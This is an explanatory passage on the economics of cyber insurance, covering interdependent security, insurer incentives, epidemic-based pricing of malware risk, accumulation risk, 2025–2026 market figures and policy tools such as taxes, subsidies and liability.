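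Nikhil Shetty, Galina Schwartz, Mark Felegyhazi and Jean Walrand reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*. Shetty (2010) sets out the model in *Design of Network Architectures*. Each firm chooses a vulnerability v between 0 and 1, and its chance of a loss is v times the network's average vulnerability. A lower v costs more. The network is so large that each firm and insurer takes the average as given.

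If insurers cannot observe a client's vulnerability, v, a market with full cover would collapse. No client would pay for protection, every v would rise to 1, and every firm would be certain to suffer a loss, so the premium would have to equal the loss. Only partial cover could survive, because clients would still bear part of any loss. For most values of the model's parameters, even partial cover has no equilibrium, and insurers sell no insurance. Where an equilibrium exists, insurance covers only a small part of the damage, and security is worse than it would be without insurance.

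The more surprising result arises when insurers observe v perfectly and write it into the contract. An example uses Shetty's equations with wealth 1, a loss of 0.75, utility 4√w for wealth w, and protection cost v − 1 − ln v.

| | Chance of a loss | Average utility of a firm |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 25% | 3.31 |
| Competing insurers that set each client's protection | 28% | 3.39 |
| A planner that insures everyone at cost and sets all protection | 18% | 3.44 |

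Competition among insurers makes firms better off because they value certainty, but attacks succeed more often than without insurance. Each insurer sets the protection a contract requires by comparing the price of protection with that one client's claims. The insurer ignores the benefit to the rest of the network, which goes to other insurers' clients, just as the firm did before it was insured. Moral hazard cannot explain the increase in successful attacks, because each client keeps the protection its contract requires.

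Insurance can also raise security in this model, but only if losses are very likely. In the example, the chance of a loss without insurance would have to exceed 58 percent. This is because a firm that is almost certain to suffer a loss faces little uncertainty, and protection can increase that uncertainty. For the single firm with a $100,000 loss, protection that cuts the probability of loss from 90 to 60 percent is worth $22,600 without insurance, and $30,000 with cover at a fair premium that depends on protection.

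Yang and Lui (2017), in *Security Adoption and Influence of Cyber-insurance Market in Heterogeneous Networks*, obtain a similar pattern with an epidemic model. When competing insurers can observe whether a firm has adopted protection, insurance encourages adoption if security is initially poor and the protection is not very good. This effect is more likely for firms with many links, which face the highest risk of infection. Without insurance, weak protection is least attractive to these firms, so competitive insurance may help them most. If insurers cannot observe adoption, Yang and Lui find that partial cover can make firms better off but gives them no extra reason to invest.

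### One insurer for everyone

An insurance policy normally pays for its holder's loss, whoever caused it. Kunreuther and Heal point out that this leaves the externality in place. If a bag transferred from one airline destroyed another airline's plane, the second airline's insurer would pay, so the first airline's insurer would have no reason to reward better baggage checks. Making the airline that caused the damage pay would fix this in principle, but it is often hard to establish who caused a loss. Courts have also limited such claims. Kunreuther and Heal cite an American ruling that someone who negligently starts a fire owes damages to the owner of the building where it began, but not to the owners of buildings it spreads to.

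A single insurer that covers every firm pays for damage at any of them. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, protection costs 95. If neither firm has invested and firm A then does, A's expected loss falls by 80 and firm B's falls by 180. An insurer that covers only A could offer a discount of at most 80, which is less than the price of protection. An insurer that covers both firms saves 260 in claims, so it can discount A's premium by the full 95 and still gain. Kunreuther and Heal claim this only for prices below 100. But the insurer would gain from A's investment at any price below 260, which covers most of the range in which the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.

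Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, proves that when firms have different costs of protection, a monopoly insurer can bring about the social optimum by charging them different premiums, while competing insurers cannot, even if cover is compulsory. As Shetty notes, the model assumes the insurer can see whether each client has invested, which rules out moral hazard.

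Massacci and colleagues question the assumption that the insurer gains from lower risk. In their model, the number of attackers depends on how well firms protect themselves. Firms affect each other only because better protection across the group makes attacks less profitable and drives attackers away. A monopolist insurer makes each firm an offer that fixes both its premium and its security spending. When losses are large, the monopolist does better by requiring too little security, because with more attackers, refusing the offer is more dangerous and firms will accept a higher premium. Competing insurers do not reduce the externality either, and insurance lowers total security spending. The monopolist's behaviour depends on attackers responding fairly quickly to changes in protection.

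The legal article *The Dark Side of Insurance* also argues that insurers in general may have reasons to let long-term risks persist, because without risks they would have nothing to sell. A cyber insurance monopoly would therefore need supervision of its prices and security requirements, or its harms could outweigh the benefits of better coordination.

### Checking clients before the contract

All the favourable results require the insurer to observe how well clients protect themselves. Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu proposed in 2017 that insurers reduce moral hazard by screening clients' security before insuring them. An insurer could, for example, scan an applicant's network from outside or pay for an audit, and base the discount on the result.

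No such check is perfect, and errors mean that the discount must be larger. Suppose that 90 percent of protected firms pass and so do 20 percent of unprotected ones, so that protection raises a firm's chance of passing by 70 percentage points. For the single firm with a $100,000 loss, a perfect check would need a discount of $13,700 to restore the incentive that the firm had without insurance. The imperfect check needs a discount of $19,500. To break even on protected clients, the insurer would charge about $8,000 to firms that pass and $27,600 to firms that fail. One in ten protected firms would fail and pay the higher price, so protected firms would still face some of the uncertainty that they bought insurance to avoid.

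Hu, Ren and Zhang (2026), in *Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry*, model a monopoly insurer that bases its discount on a score compiled before signing, from a client's finances, past claims, incident reports and audits. The insurer cannot see how much effort the client puts into security afterwards. In their model, clients make more effort when discounts are larger and less when cover is more generous. They also make less effort when their neighbours protect themselves better, which is a form of free riding. Because the score is fixed before the contract starts, a client that later cuts its security keeps the discount.

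Any single check has the same weakness. Target, for instance, passed its certification shortly before its breach. Hu and colleagues add that some firms do not know their own risk, either because they are in new industries with little incident history or because they do not want to pay for an outside assessment.

### Risk pools and shared security firms

Firms could also insure each other through risk pools, in which members share their losses. In *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013) find that a pool works alongside ordinary insurance when firms spend too much on security because one firm's protection pushes attackers toward others.

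The ten firms each bought a $5,000 measure to send a criminal group to another firm. If they share the yearly loss of $100,000 equally, each pays $10,000 whichever firm the group attacks. The measure then saves its buyer nothing, so all ten firms can stop paying for it.

Zhao and colleagues find that firms have no incentive to adopt a pool when protection makes other firms safer, because sharing losses dilutes each firm's reward for investing in security. If a member of a ten-firm pool buys protection that cuts its own expected losses by $10,000 and the other nine members' by $3,000 in total, it gets back only a tenth of the $13,000 saved, or $1,300. A pool therefore suits cases where protecting one firm diverts attacks to others, but in most of the contagion models, protecting one firm makes others safer.

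Their alternative for contagion is a managed security firm, which runs protection for many clients. In the example of the contractor and the retailer, a firm that protected both and was liable for their losses would buy the $15,000 scanner, because it would count the retailer's $100,000 of indirect losses as its own. The managed security firm has the same incentive as the monopoly insurer, but it operates the protection itself and so does not have to check it.

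Zhao and colleagues find that all firms outsource their security together in equilibrium only if there are few of them. A firm that stays out can free ride on the safety of the others.

### Choosing protection and cover together

Most of these models simplify either the network or the choice of cover. *Cybersecurity Investments and Cyber Insurance Purchases in a Non-cooperative Game* (Boonen, Feng and Tong, 2025) lets each firm in a network choose both q, its probability of being immune, and a, the share of its loss that insurance covers. It uses the contagion model of Acemoglu and colleagues, with an attacker who picks targets at random. Protection costs c(q). Full cover costs π, which does not depend on q, so a firm gets no discount for better protection.

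Boonen and colleagues prove that a firm wants less protection when it has more cover, and less cover when it has more protection. They call the two "strategic complements", but the usual term is substitutes. The finding agrees with Öğüt and colleagues' conclusion for insurers that cannot verify protection, as one would expect with a fixed premium.

In numerical examples with exponential utility, firms' security investments can be strategic complements, meaning that more investment by one firm leads others to invest more. When a neighbour becomes safer, a firm with partial cover needs less insurance and buys less. It then bears more of its own loss, so it invests more in protection. In a star of five firms with a possible loss of 1, raising the hub's price of full cover from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the hub's protection from 2 to 8 percent. The outer firms' price stays the same, but their protection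 rises from 0.7 to 3 percent and their cover falls from 89 to 58 percent. Without insurance, a safer hub would have led them to invest less.

An equilibrium exists if the marginal cost of protection rises steeply enough for every firm:

c″(q) > π / (R(1 − q)²)

R measures how strongly the firm dislikes its possible loss. With exponential utility and a fixed loss, R is the coefficient of risk aversion times the loss. If the cost curve is too flat, a small change by a neighbour can make a firm jump from high cover and little protection to low cover and a lot of protection, and the firms' choices may never settle. A steeper cost curve still guarantees a single equilibrium. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

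Boonen and colleagues also prove that identical firms in a symmetric network protect themselves too little in equilibrium, and so buy more insurance than is best for the group. Their table for five fully connected firms obscures this result because it presents the values that maximise the firms' joint benefit as the equilibrium. This happens because the calculation lets the other firms' protection change along with the firm's own. Their separate results for firms with four links, from networks of every shape, match the true equilibrium. The table below compares the two.

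| Price of full cover | Equilibrium: protection | Equilibrium: cover | Best for the group: protection | Best for the group: cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 88% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 54% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 21% | 30% | 0% |

Firms invest more in protection when insurance is more expensive, both in equilibrium and in the group's best choice, and the gap between the two is large at the higher prices. However, no insurer could offer cover at these prices for long. At a price of 0.6, each firm in equilibrium has a 74 percent chance of a loss, so full cover would cost the insurer 0.74 on average. Boonen and colleagues treat the price as given and leave modelling an insurer that sets its own premium to later work. The example therefore shows how firms react to cheap insurance, but not whether a market would supply it.

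### What insurers do in practice

In the theory, insurers check how well clients are protected and charge better-protected clients less. There is limited evidence that they do the first. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (2018) describes a study in which Franke interviewed 15 insurance professionals in Sweden. Their answers suggest that insurers guide clients toward adopting security controls. Franke did not measure whether clients then spent more on security, and insurers have an interest in describing themselves as helpful.

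Insurers also collect information through application forms, which record what an applicant says about its security on one day. The forms help insurers reject the riskiest applicants or charge them more, but do little to stop a client from relaxing its security afterwards. Boonen and colleagues justify their fixed premium partly by arguing that an insurer may not observe its clients' security continuously and may be slow to adjust prices when it changes.

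Limited data also make it hard for insurers to reward protection accurately. To set the discount that the models call for, an insurer needs to know how much a measure such as two-factor log-in lowers expected claims, but Hu and colleagues note that firms are reluctant to disclose breaches for fear of harming their reputation. Counting the benefit to a client's neighbours would be harder still, since even researchers have not measured it.

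Insurance may also change attackers' behaviour. Boonen and colleagues mention reports that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, increasingly target insured organisations. They also mention a debate over whether cover makes victims more willing to pay. If the reports are right, buying insurance makes a firm more likely to be attacked, and the premium has to reflect that added risk.

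## Pricing insurance when losses spread

Insurers hold capital to pay claims in a bad year. The investors who provide the capital expect a return, which clients pay for through their premiums. For car accidents or house fires, this adds little to the price because the losses of many independent clients average out. Malware losses may not average out, because one outbreak can cause claims from a large share of an insurer's clients. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

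### The same expected loss, forty times the capital

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a given year. It expects 20 claims a year, or $2 million, so the fair premium is $2,000 per client. It wants enough money to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, the standard in EU insurance law.

If the losses are independent, the insurer has to prepare for 32 claims, or $3.2 million. Premiums supply $2 million, and capital covers the other $1.2 million.

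Suppose each client has only a 1 percent chance of a loss in 49 years out of 50, but an outbreak in the fiftieth year raises the chance to 51 percent. The average chance is still 2 percent, so the insurer still expects 20 claims a year. But it now has to prepare for about 520 claims, which would cost $52 million, so it needs $50 million of capital.

If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the capital costs each client about $100 a year when losses are independent and $4,000 when an outbreak is possible. The premiums are then about $2,100 and $6,000 for the same expected loss.

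Finding more clients solves the problem only if losses are independent:

| | Capital per client, 1,000 clients | Capital per client, 100,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $1,200 | $115 |
| Rare outbreak | $50,100 | $49,100 |

The reason is in the formula for the variance of the share of clients that make a claim:

variance = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Here p is each client's chance of a loss, n is the number of clients, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two clients. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as n grows. In the outbreak example ρ is 0.25, so the variance never falls below a quarter of p(1 − p), however many clients the insurer has.

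An insurer's own records may not show the problem. At a premium of $2,000, the insurer pays about $1,000 per client in a year without an outbreak, so its loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) is about 50 percent. The business looks very profitable in 49 years out of 50, although the premium only just covers average claims and leaves nothing for investors. An insurer with ten years of data has an 82 percent chance of never having seen an outbreak.

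### Contagion and shared failure

The model an insurer needs depends on why losses cluster. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* calls risks idiosyncratic if they are independent, systematic if they are correlated through a shared weakness, and systemic if they come from contagion between connected clients or from the way firms and attackers react to each other.

For idiosyncratic risks, an insurer can group similar clients, multiply the expected number of claims by their average size, and add a safety margin. For systematic risks, it can use the same method but let the claim rate vary randomly (a Cox process), so that all clients' rates rise together when, for example, attackers discover a flaw in a program they all use. Systemic risks need an epidemic or network model.

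The outage of 19 July 2024 was systematic. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed their Windows computers and kept them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand.

The CrowdStrike crash did not spread from one computer to another, so its reproduction number was zero. A firm with a different security product kept its computers running even if all its trading partners used CrowdStrike, although it could still lose money when their systems stopped. Separating firms' networks would not have helped. An insurer could have limited its losses only by limiting how many of its clients used CrowdStrike.

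The outbreak in the worked example could be a shared failure or a worm, and the insurer would need the same capital for either. But one client's protection can prevent claims from others only if the cause is a worm. For a shared failure, the insurer needs a list of the products each client uses, while for a worm it needs to know how clients connect to each other. An insurer would have needed both for NotPetya, which entered through a shared tax program and then spread by itself.

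Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, note that insurers have little information about their clients' suppliers and even less about those suppliers' own suppliers. Many clients also depend on the same few companies. Three providers account for more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025.

Losses can also build up in policies that insurers never priced for cyber risk. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 85 percent of insured NotPetya losses were claims on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyber attacks. Insurers have since clarified much of this wording. They also limit accumulation by excluding events such as war and power grid failures, and often cover losses from a supplier's outage only if the policy names the supplier. A customer of a NotPetya victim might therefore have had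 no cover for its missed deliveries.

### Three epidemic pricing models

In 2018, Fahrenwaldt, Weber and Weske published one of the first pricing models for contagious malware. Its inputs are a map of the links between firms, the infection and recovery rates of the SIS model, and the likely size of claims. Claims occur at random while the malware spreads, and the model calculates the expected total claims, which the insurer can use to set a price. Na and colleagues report the main finding, that the shape of the network strongly affects the price. Shape matters because networks with almost the same number of links can have very different epidemic thresholds, as the ring and the star of 101 computers did.

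Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also found that rough approximations fail when payments are not proportional to losses. Suppose two clients each have a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000, and a reinsurer, which insures insurers, pays only the part of the total above $100,000. If the losses are independent, both occur 1 percent of the time and the reinsurer pays $1,000 on average. If they always occur together, it pays $10,000 on average. The expected total loss is $20,000 in both cases, so a model that gives only each client's chance of infection cannot price the contract.

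Xu and Hua (2019) also used an SIS model on a network, with infections from neighbours and from outside. Their inputs include a loss function and a rule for setting the premium. Exact infection probabilities are hard to calculate because every combination of infected and healthy nodes needs its own equation, and a network of 20 nodes has more than a million combinations. Xu and Hua therefore derived upper bounds on the probabilities, both for the usual model, in which an infection's chance of ending does not depend on how long it has lasted, and for models without that assumption.

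A premium based on an upper bound on infection risk is safe for the insurer but can be expensive for the client. Suppose two linked firms each catch malware from outside at a rate of 1 percent a day, pass it on at 10 percent a day and recover at 10 percent a day. Each is infected 16 percent of the time. Treating their infections as independent gives an upper bound of 27 percent, which overestimates the risk because an infected firm's neighbour is often already infected. A premium based on this bound would be about 70 percent too high.

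The recovery rate strongly affected the premiums Xu and Hua calculated. In the earlier SIS example with weak contagion, doubling the recovery rate lowers the infected share from 15 to 6 percent. If each infected day costs $1,000, the expected yearly loss falls from about $54,000 to $22,000. A client's premium may therefore depend more on how fast it removes malware than on how well it keeps malware out.

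Antonio and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to clustering, where a firm's neighbours also have links to each other. Clustering slows the spread because more infection attempts hit firms that already have the malware. Accounting for clustering gave more accurate premiums on both artificial and real networks.

Hillairet and Lopez (2021) modeled a worldwide SIR outbreak, such as WannaCry, and assumed that an insurer's clients catch the malware from the world at large and not from each other, so the model doesn't need a map of the links between clients. It uses the rates of the global outbreak and the number of clients to estimate how many clients are infected at each moment, with a range of uncertainty. They used it to study how much quick reaction and repair reduce the insurer's losses, and whether the peak of infections would overwhelm the teams the insurer sends to help clients.

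With a reproduction number of 3, an insurer with 1,000 clients would face 940 infections, 300 of them at the same time. If the clients halved their daily risk of infection, the total would fall only to 756, because the malware would have so many chances to reach each of them. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the same measure would cut infections from 583 to 354.

In this set-up the clients are too few to affect the outbreak, so one client's protection does nothing for the others. The model can estimate the expected number of claims, but not the discount a client deserves for making its neighbours safer. A 2022 extension by Hillairet, Lopez and others, which needs only limited data, divides firms into groups that infect each other at different rates.

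### Outbreaks among firms with subsidiaries

*A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) models a firm as one or more subsidiaries, with malware spreading more easily within a firm than between firms.

Infection from outside depends on the state of the epidemic. Each susceptible subsidiary catches the malware at a daily rate Y, the force of infection:

Y = (sum over k of βₖ × k × Iₖ) / N

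Iₖ is the number of infected groups of k subsidiaries relative to the number of firms, βₖ is the rate at which they infect others, and N is the average number of subsidiaries per firm. Y rises and falls with the outbreak. When the first subsidiary of a firm catches the malware, each of the firm's other subsidiaries immediately catches it with probability a. The infected subsidiaries then form a group that can infect other firms, while the rest remain susceptible. The rates and the probability a also vary randomly around their long-run averages, which makes some simulated outbreaks worse than others.

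If Λ is the sum of Y over the whole outbreak, a firm with K subsidiaries escapes the outbreak with probability e^(−KΛ). Hillairet and colleagues fitted the model to LockBit ransomware attacks from May to July 2024 and estimated that a was 59 percent. The table is based on their results for a 100-day outbreak, and its last two columns are calculated from the fitted values.

| Subsidiaries | Chance that the firm is hit | Average share of its subsidiaries hit | Length of an infection |
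|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 1.5 days |
| 3 | 50% | 36% | 2.7 days |
| 12 | 94% | 58% | 4.6 days |

One sentence in the article says that larger firms are less likely to catch the malware, but the results show that they are more likely to. Large firms are also infected earlier in the outbreak.

Infection between subsidiaries of the same firm also sustains the epidemic. With the fitted values, an infected subsidiary passes the malware to only about 0.8 subsidiaries of other firms, too few for an outbreak. But each of these then infects sister companies, which raises the reproduction number to about 1.4. If firms separated their subsidiaries' systems well enough to cut a from 59 to below 18 percent, the outbreak would die out, even if contact between firms did not change. Such separation would protect other firms too, so each firm has a reason to leave it to the others.

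### Effects on revenue and on a portfolio

Each subsidiary's revenue grows at its own average rate with random fluctuations. While infected, a subsidiary loses a random share of its revenue, 83 percent on average. Its revenue then returns to the level it would have had without the attack. Averaged over all simulations, the loss never exceeds about 7 percent of a firm's daily revenue, but in a single simulated outbreak it sometimes reaches 75 percent.

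An attack in this model therefore costs a firm some days of revenue but does not reduce its long-term growth. That may be too optimistic, because customers of NotPetya's victims became more likely to change suppliers.

Hillairet and colleagues based their insurance results on data on 2,929 firms in the Paris region, but they report losses only for the 621 firms with at least two subsidiaries. Those 621 firms have a combined revenue of €39 million a day. One outbreak typically costs the insurer about €51 million, or 1.3 days of that revenue, and the cost exceeds €55 million in about 6 percent of simulations.

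Hillairet and colleagues assume an average of 0.105 outbreaks per 100 days, so there is a 90 percent chance of none in that period. Claims then average about €5.4 million per 100 days, but there is roughly a 1 percent chance that they exceed €55 million. As in the worked example, the insurer needs many times its expected claims in reserve.

In the simulations, the cost of an outbreak varied little and was never below €40 million. The random changes in the fitted rates are small, so every simulated outbreak resembles LockBit. An insurer faces more uncertainty than this, since the next outbreak may spread quite differently.

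The insurer in the model also covers all of the lost revenue, but real policies have limits and deductibles. An infection at a firm with two subsidiaries lasts about 2.2 days, so a policy that paid nothing for the first day would cut the claim by 45 percent.

### Which numbers come from data

The full model has 672 coefficients to estimate. Hillairet and colleagues made simplifying assumptions that reduced these to six, and they took the other inputs from several sources.

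| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Firms' revenue and growth | Observed, from annual revenue figures since 2010 |
| LockBit victims per day | Observed, from public reports |
| Number of subsidiaries | Inferred from the firm's revenue |
| Victims by firm size | Inferred from the industries that ransomware hits most |
| Infection and recovery rates, number of exposed firms | Fitted to the victim counts |
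| Share of revenue lost | Assumed |
| Frequency of outbreaks | Assumed |

Expected claims are proportional to both assumed inputs, so the fair premium would fall by about half if an infected subsidiary lost 40 percent of its revenue instead of 83, or if outbreaks were half as common.

The model correctly puts the LockBit peak on day 38 and overestimates its height by 16 percent. But Hillairet and colleagues fitted the model to this same outbreak, so the result does not show that it could predict another one. Their data also contain no recovery times. The procedure seems to compare the daily number of new victims with the number of infected firms in the model, and these are similar only if firms recover within a day or two. But Jaguar Land Rover's production lines were stopped for five weeks. Since claims grow with the length of the interruption, slower recovery could make them many times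 larger.

It is also uncertain whether the LockBit attacks spread from firm to firm. The number of victims rose, peaked and fell, as in an SIR model, but criminals choosing victims one by one can produce the same curve. LockBit was recovering from a police operation in February 2024, which could explain part of the rise. If the attacks were not contagious, the estimated reproduction number is meaningless and separating subsidiaries would not end the outbreak.

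Even a well-fitted model can go out of date. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) cites CrowdStrike's estimate that the average time to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. AI has also made flaws easier to find. One AI system found thousands across all the main operating systems and browsers, and 99 percent of them had no patch when its developer disclosed them. Infection rates from 2024 may therefore be too low for an outbreak in 2026.

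Insurers supplement their limited claims data with scenarios and catastrophe models, which estimate the cost of extreme events. Currat and colleagues point out that only a few vendors supply these models. If one of them underestimates a type of outbreak, several insurers may charge too little to cover it at the same time.

### The market in 2026

North America accounts for about two thirds of cyber insurance premiums worldwide. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, publishes yearly figures for the US market. Hinton gives these for 2025:

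| | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $9.46 billion | +3.5% |
| Claims reported by domestic insurers | 56,323 | +20% |
| Domestic policies in force | 5.84 million | +33% |
| Loss ratio | 53% | up from 48.7% |

Even the small rise in premiums may be misleading. The rating agency AM Best considers premiums basically flat because one insurer, Beazley, moved existing business to the United States from abroad, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

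The number of claims per policy fell by about 10 percent because policies grew faster than claims. Most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another policy and bring in only 4 percent of premiums. Large companies became more expensive to insure. At the insurer Chubb, whose data the NAIC cites, claims from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled to $4.4 million, so the expected cost per policy rose by about a third.

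US rates nonetheless fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. According to Reinsurance News, the reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that rates worldwide fell by about 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, and that insurers are still offering more cover than clients want to buy. Competition can therefore push prices down even while the risk of a large outbreak grows.

A loss ratio of 53 percent does not show whether premiums are high enough. The insurer in the worked example had a ratio of about 50 percent in normal years, yet its premiums were far too low for the capital it needed. The NAIC calls accumulation the defining challenge of the current market and says the rate cuts do not yet reflect the growing threats.

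Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers about 1 percent of global economic losses from cyber incidents. That share is uncertain because estimates of the losses range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Insurers worldwide collected $15.3 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2024. If they paid half of that in claims, they covered just under 1 percent of the lowest loss estimate and less than 0.1 percent of the highest.

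A September 2026 study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics concludes that the worst cyber risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity", so governments and capital markets would have to share them (reported in Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*). The study analysed the risk disclosures of 91 large US companies, 98 percent of which consider cyber attacks a risk. The disclosures do not show how much an extreme event would cost or how much insurers could pay. Swiss Re would also benefit if governments took on the largest losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, also considers extreme cyber losses too large or too uncertain for insurers and reinsurers to carry alone. It cites a study suggesting that even cautious forecasts of market growth would require five times as much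 capital.

Some of that capital could come from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The NAIC counts more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds placed in 2025. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) cites a lower figure from the rating agency Fitch, which puts cyber at about 1.4 percent of a $63 billion market for insurance-linked securities, or just under $0.9 billion. Fitch attributes the small share to the difficulty of modelling cyber risk well enough to satisfy investors.

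## Public policy and shared defence

How long a policy must last depends on why firms fail to protect themselves. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, protection is worth 100 to a firm whose neighbours are all protected. If it costs 95, a temporary policy is enough, because firms will keep investing after it ends. If it costs 150, each firm wants to stop investing as soon as the policy ends. If protection merely diverts attackers to other firms, encouraging it can leave everyone worse off.

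### The minimum tax

Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest tax t on unprotected firms that makes all of them invest. Without a tax, a firm invests whatever it expects of the others only if protection costs less than p(L − X), where X is the expected loss that unprotected firms pass on to it. The tax has to cover the gap between this limit and the price of protection, c:

t > c − p(L − X)

With ten firms and the earlier numbers, the limit was about 82 if a failure can reach only one other firm, so at a price of 95 the tax has to be about 13. If a failure can reach all the others, the limit was about 13, so at the same price the tax has to be about 82. The table adds the case of more expensive protection.

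| Price of protection | Tax that starts investment, failure reaches one firm | Tax that starts investment, failure can reach all | Tax that keeps everyone investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 13 | 82 | 0 |
| 150 | 68 | 137 | 50 |

At a price of 95, the government could repeal the tax once all ten firms had protection. At 150, it would have to keep a tax of at least 50 permanently. If the tax works, it raises no revenue at either price, because no firm is left unprotected to pay it.

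A subsidy of the same size has the same effect on a firm's choice, but the government has to pay for it. Paying about 82 to each of ten computer owners would cost 816. Approaching the owners one at a time is cheaper, because each new investor makes protection more valuable to the next. The first owner needs about 82, the fifth 62 and the tenth nothing, and the payments to all the owners total 509. Together, the ten owners would save about 7,800.

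Kunreuther and Heal leave open whether firms that endanger others more should pay a higher tax. If such a tax is politically impossible, they suggest screening only the bags that passengers transfer to other airlines. A comparable rule for computer networks would cover only the log-ins and connections that reach another firm's systems.

### Choosing whom to subsidise

*Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) studies free protection for a few firms when attacks arrive at random times and firms differ in how heavily they discount future losses. Firms that discount heavily care little about a distant attack. Firms that hardly discount may also refuse to invest, because they expect a neighbour to infect them sooner or later and protection only delays it.

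In Zhuang and Bier's example, the most willing firm invests once one other firm has protection, the next once two others have it, and so on, while the least willing never invests voluntarily. If there are ten firms and the least willing one gets free protection, the other nine invest one by one. If the most willing one gets it instead, no other firm invests, because the next most willing needs two others to have protection first. Zhuang and Bier's general formula for the number of investors reverses these results, but their worked case is right. A subsidy programme that gives priority to the keenest applicants can therefore achieve very little.

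Free protection also guards against mistakes. In the ten-computer case with a price of 50, if everyone is investing and three owners let their protection lapse, the others keep investing, but a fourth lapse makes the rest stop. If six owners have permanent free protection, the other four always want to invest, even if some of them make mistakes.

### When a subsidy does harm

Suppose again that a criminal group attacks one of ten firms each year, causing a loss of $100,000, and that a visible security measure only diverts the group to a firm without it. If the measure costs $12,000 a year, no firm buys it first, because it would reduce that firm's expected loss by only $10,000. If the government pays $3,000 of each firm's cost, all ten firms buy it. Each still has a 10 percent risk, and the firms and the government together spend $120,000 a year on the measure. The firms would keep buying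 it after the subsidy ended, because a firm that dropped it would become the certain target.

Hidden protection also benefits people who don't buy it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of Lojack, a device that helps police find stolen cars and that thieves cannot see. Its benefit to society was up to 15 times its cost in high-crime areas, and buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit. A subsidy for computer security therefore does more good if it pays for measures attackers cannot see, such as monitoring inside a network, than if it pays for visible ones.

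### Charging firms for indirect losses

A single tax suits identical firms. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, works out what to charge in a large network where firms have different numbers of links and can spend any amount. A firm with d links that spends a on security has the expected cost

(direct attacks + d × e) × p(a) × L + a

Here p(a) is the chance that an attack succeeds, and e is the average number of attacks that arrive through one neighbour. Unlike in Kunreuther and Heal's game, every successful attack does its own damage. The number e rises with the vulnerability of the average neighbour. If it rises in proportion to that vulnerability raised to the power b, firms that minimise their own costs reach the social optimum when each pays a penalty of

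b × the firm's own losses from indirect attacks

Basing the penalty on what a firm suffers works because links carry infections both ways. A firm with twice as many links, or twice the chance of falling to an attack, suffers twice as many indirect infections and passes on twice as many.

Suppose each firm has ten links and faces a direct attack once in ten years, b is 1, and a successful attack costs $100,000. Spending $1,000 halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and spending $9,000 cuts it to a tenth. The number of attacks a year through each neighbour equals that neighbour's chance of falling to an attack.

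| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | $9,300 | $11,900 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| Losses plus security spending | $19,700 | $18,700 |
| Penalty | none | $6,000 |

The penalty saves each firm $1,000 but costs it $6,000, so firms gain only if the government returns the money in a way that does not depend on their losses, for example in equal shares.

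In La's simulations, the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum is wider when b is 2 than when it is 1.1, and wider in more densely connected networks. La also finds that a firm with a fixed number of links is safer when its neighbours have more links, because well-connected neighbours invest more. The firm then invests less itself. An earlier study by La found that such networks are nevertheless more likely to suffer a large cascade of infections.

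Applying the rule requires estimating b and distinguishing indirect attacks from direct ones. For hubs, La suggests using total losses instead, since most attacks on them are indirect. But a charge based on reported losses gives firms a reason to hide breaches.

### Liability

Under liability, a firm pays for the losses it causes. In the two-firm game with a loss of 1,000, requiring firms to compensate each other in full for losses they pass on raises the value of protection from 80 to 280 for a firm whose neighbour is unprotected. Both firms therefore invest whenever protection costs less than 280, which is exactly when investment by both minimises their combined cost.

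The difficulty is proving where an infection came from. If victims could identify the source in only a quarter of cases, protection would be worth 130, so firms would still refuse to pay 150 for it. Kunreuther and Heal knew of no court that had held one party liable for another's loss for failing to invest in protection. They thought the cost of settling disputes was a reason to leave each party with its own losses unless another was clearly negligent.

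Small firms may also be unable to pay for the losses they cause. The contractor in the earlier example would buy the $15,000 scanner only if it expected to pay at least $50,000 when an attacker used its log-in to reach the retailer. A contractor with less than $50,000 to lose would not buy the scanner, even though such an attack would cost the retailer $1 million.

### Who should carry security duties

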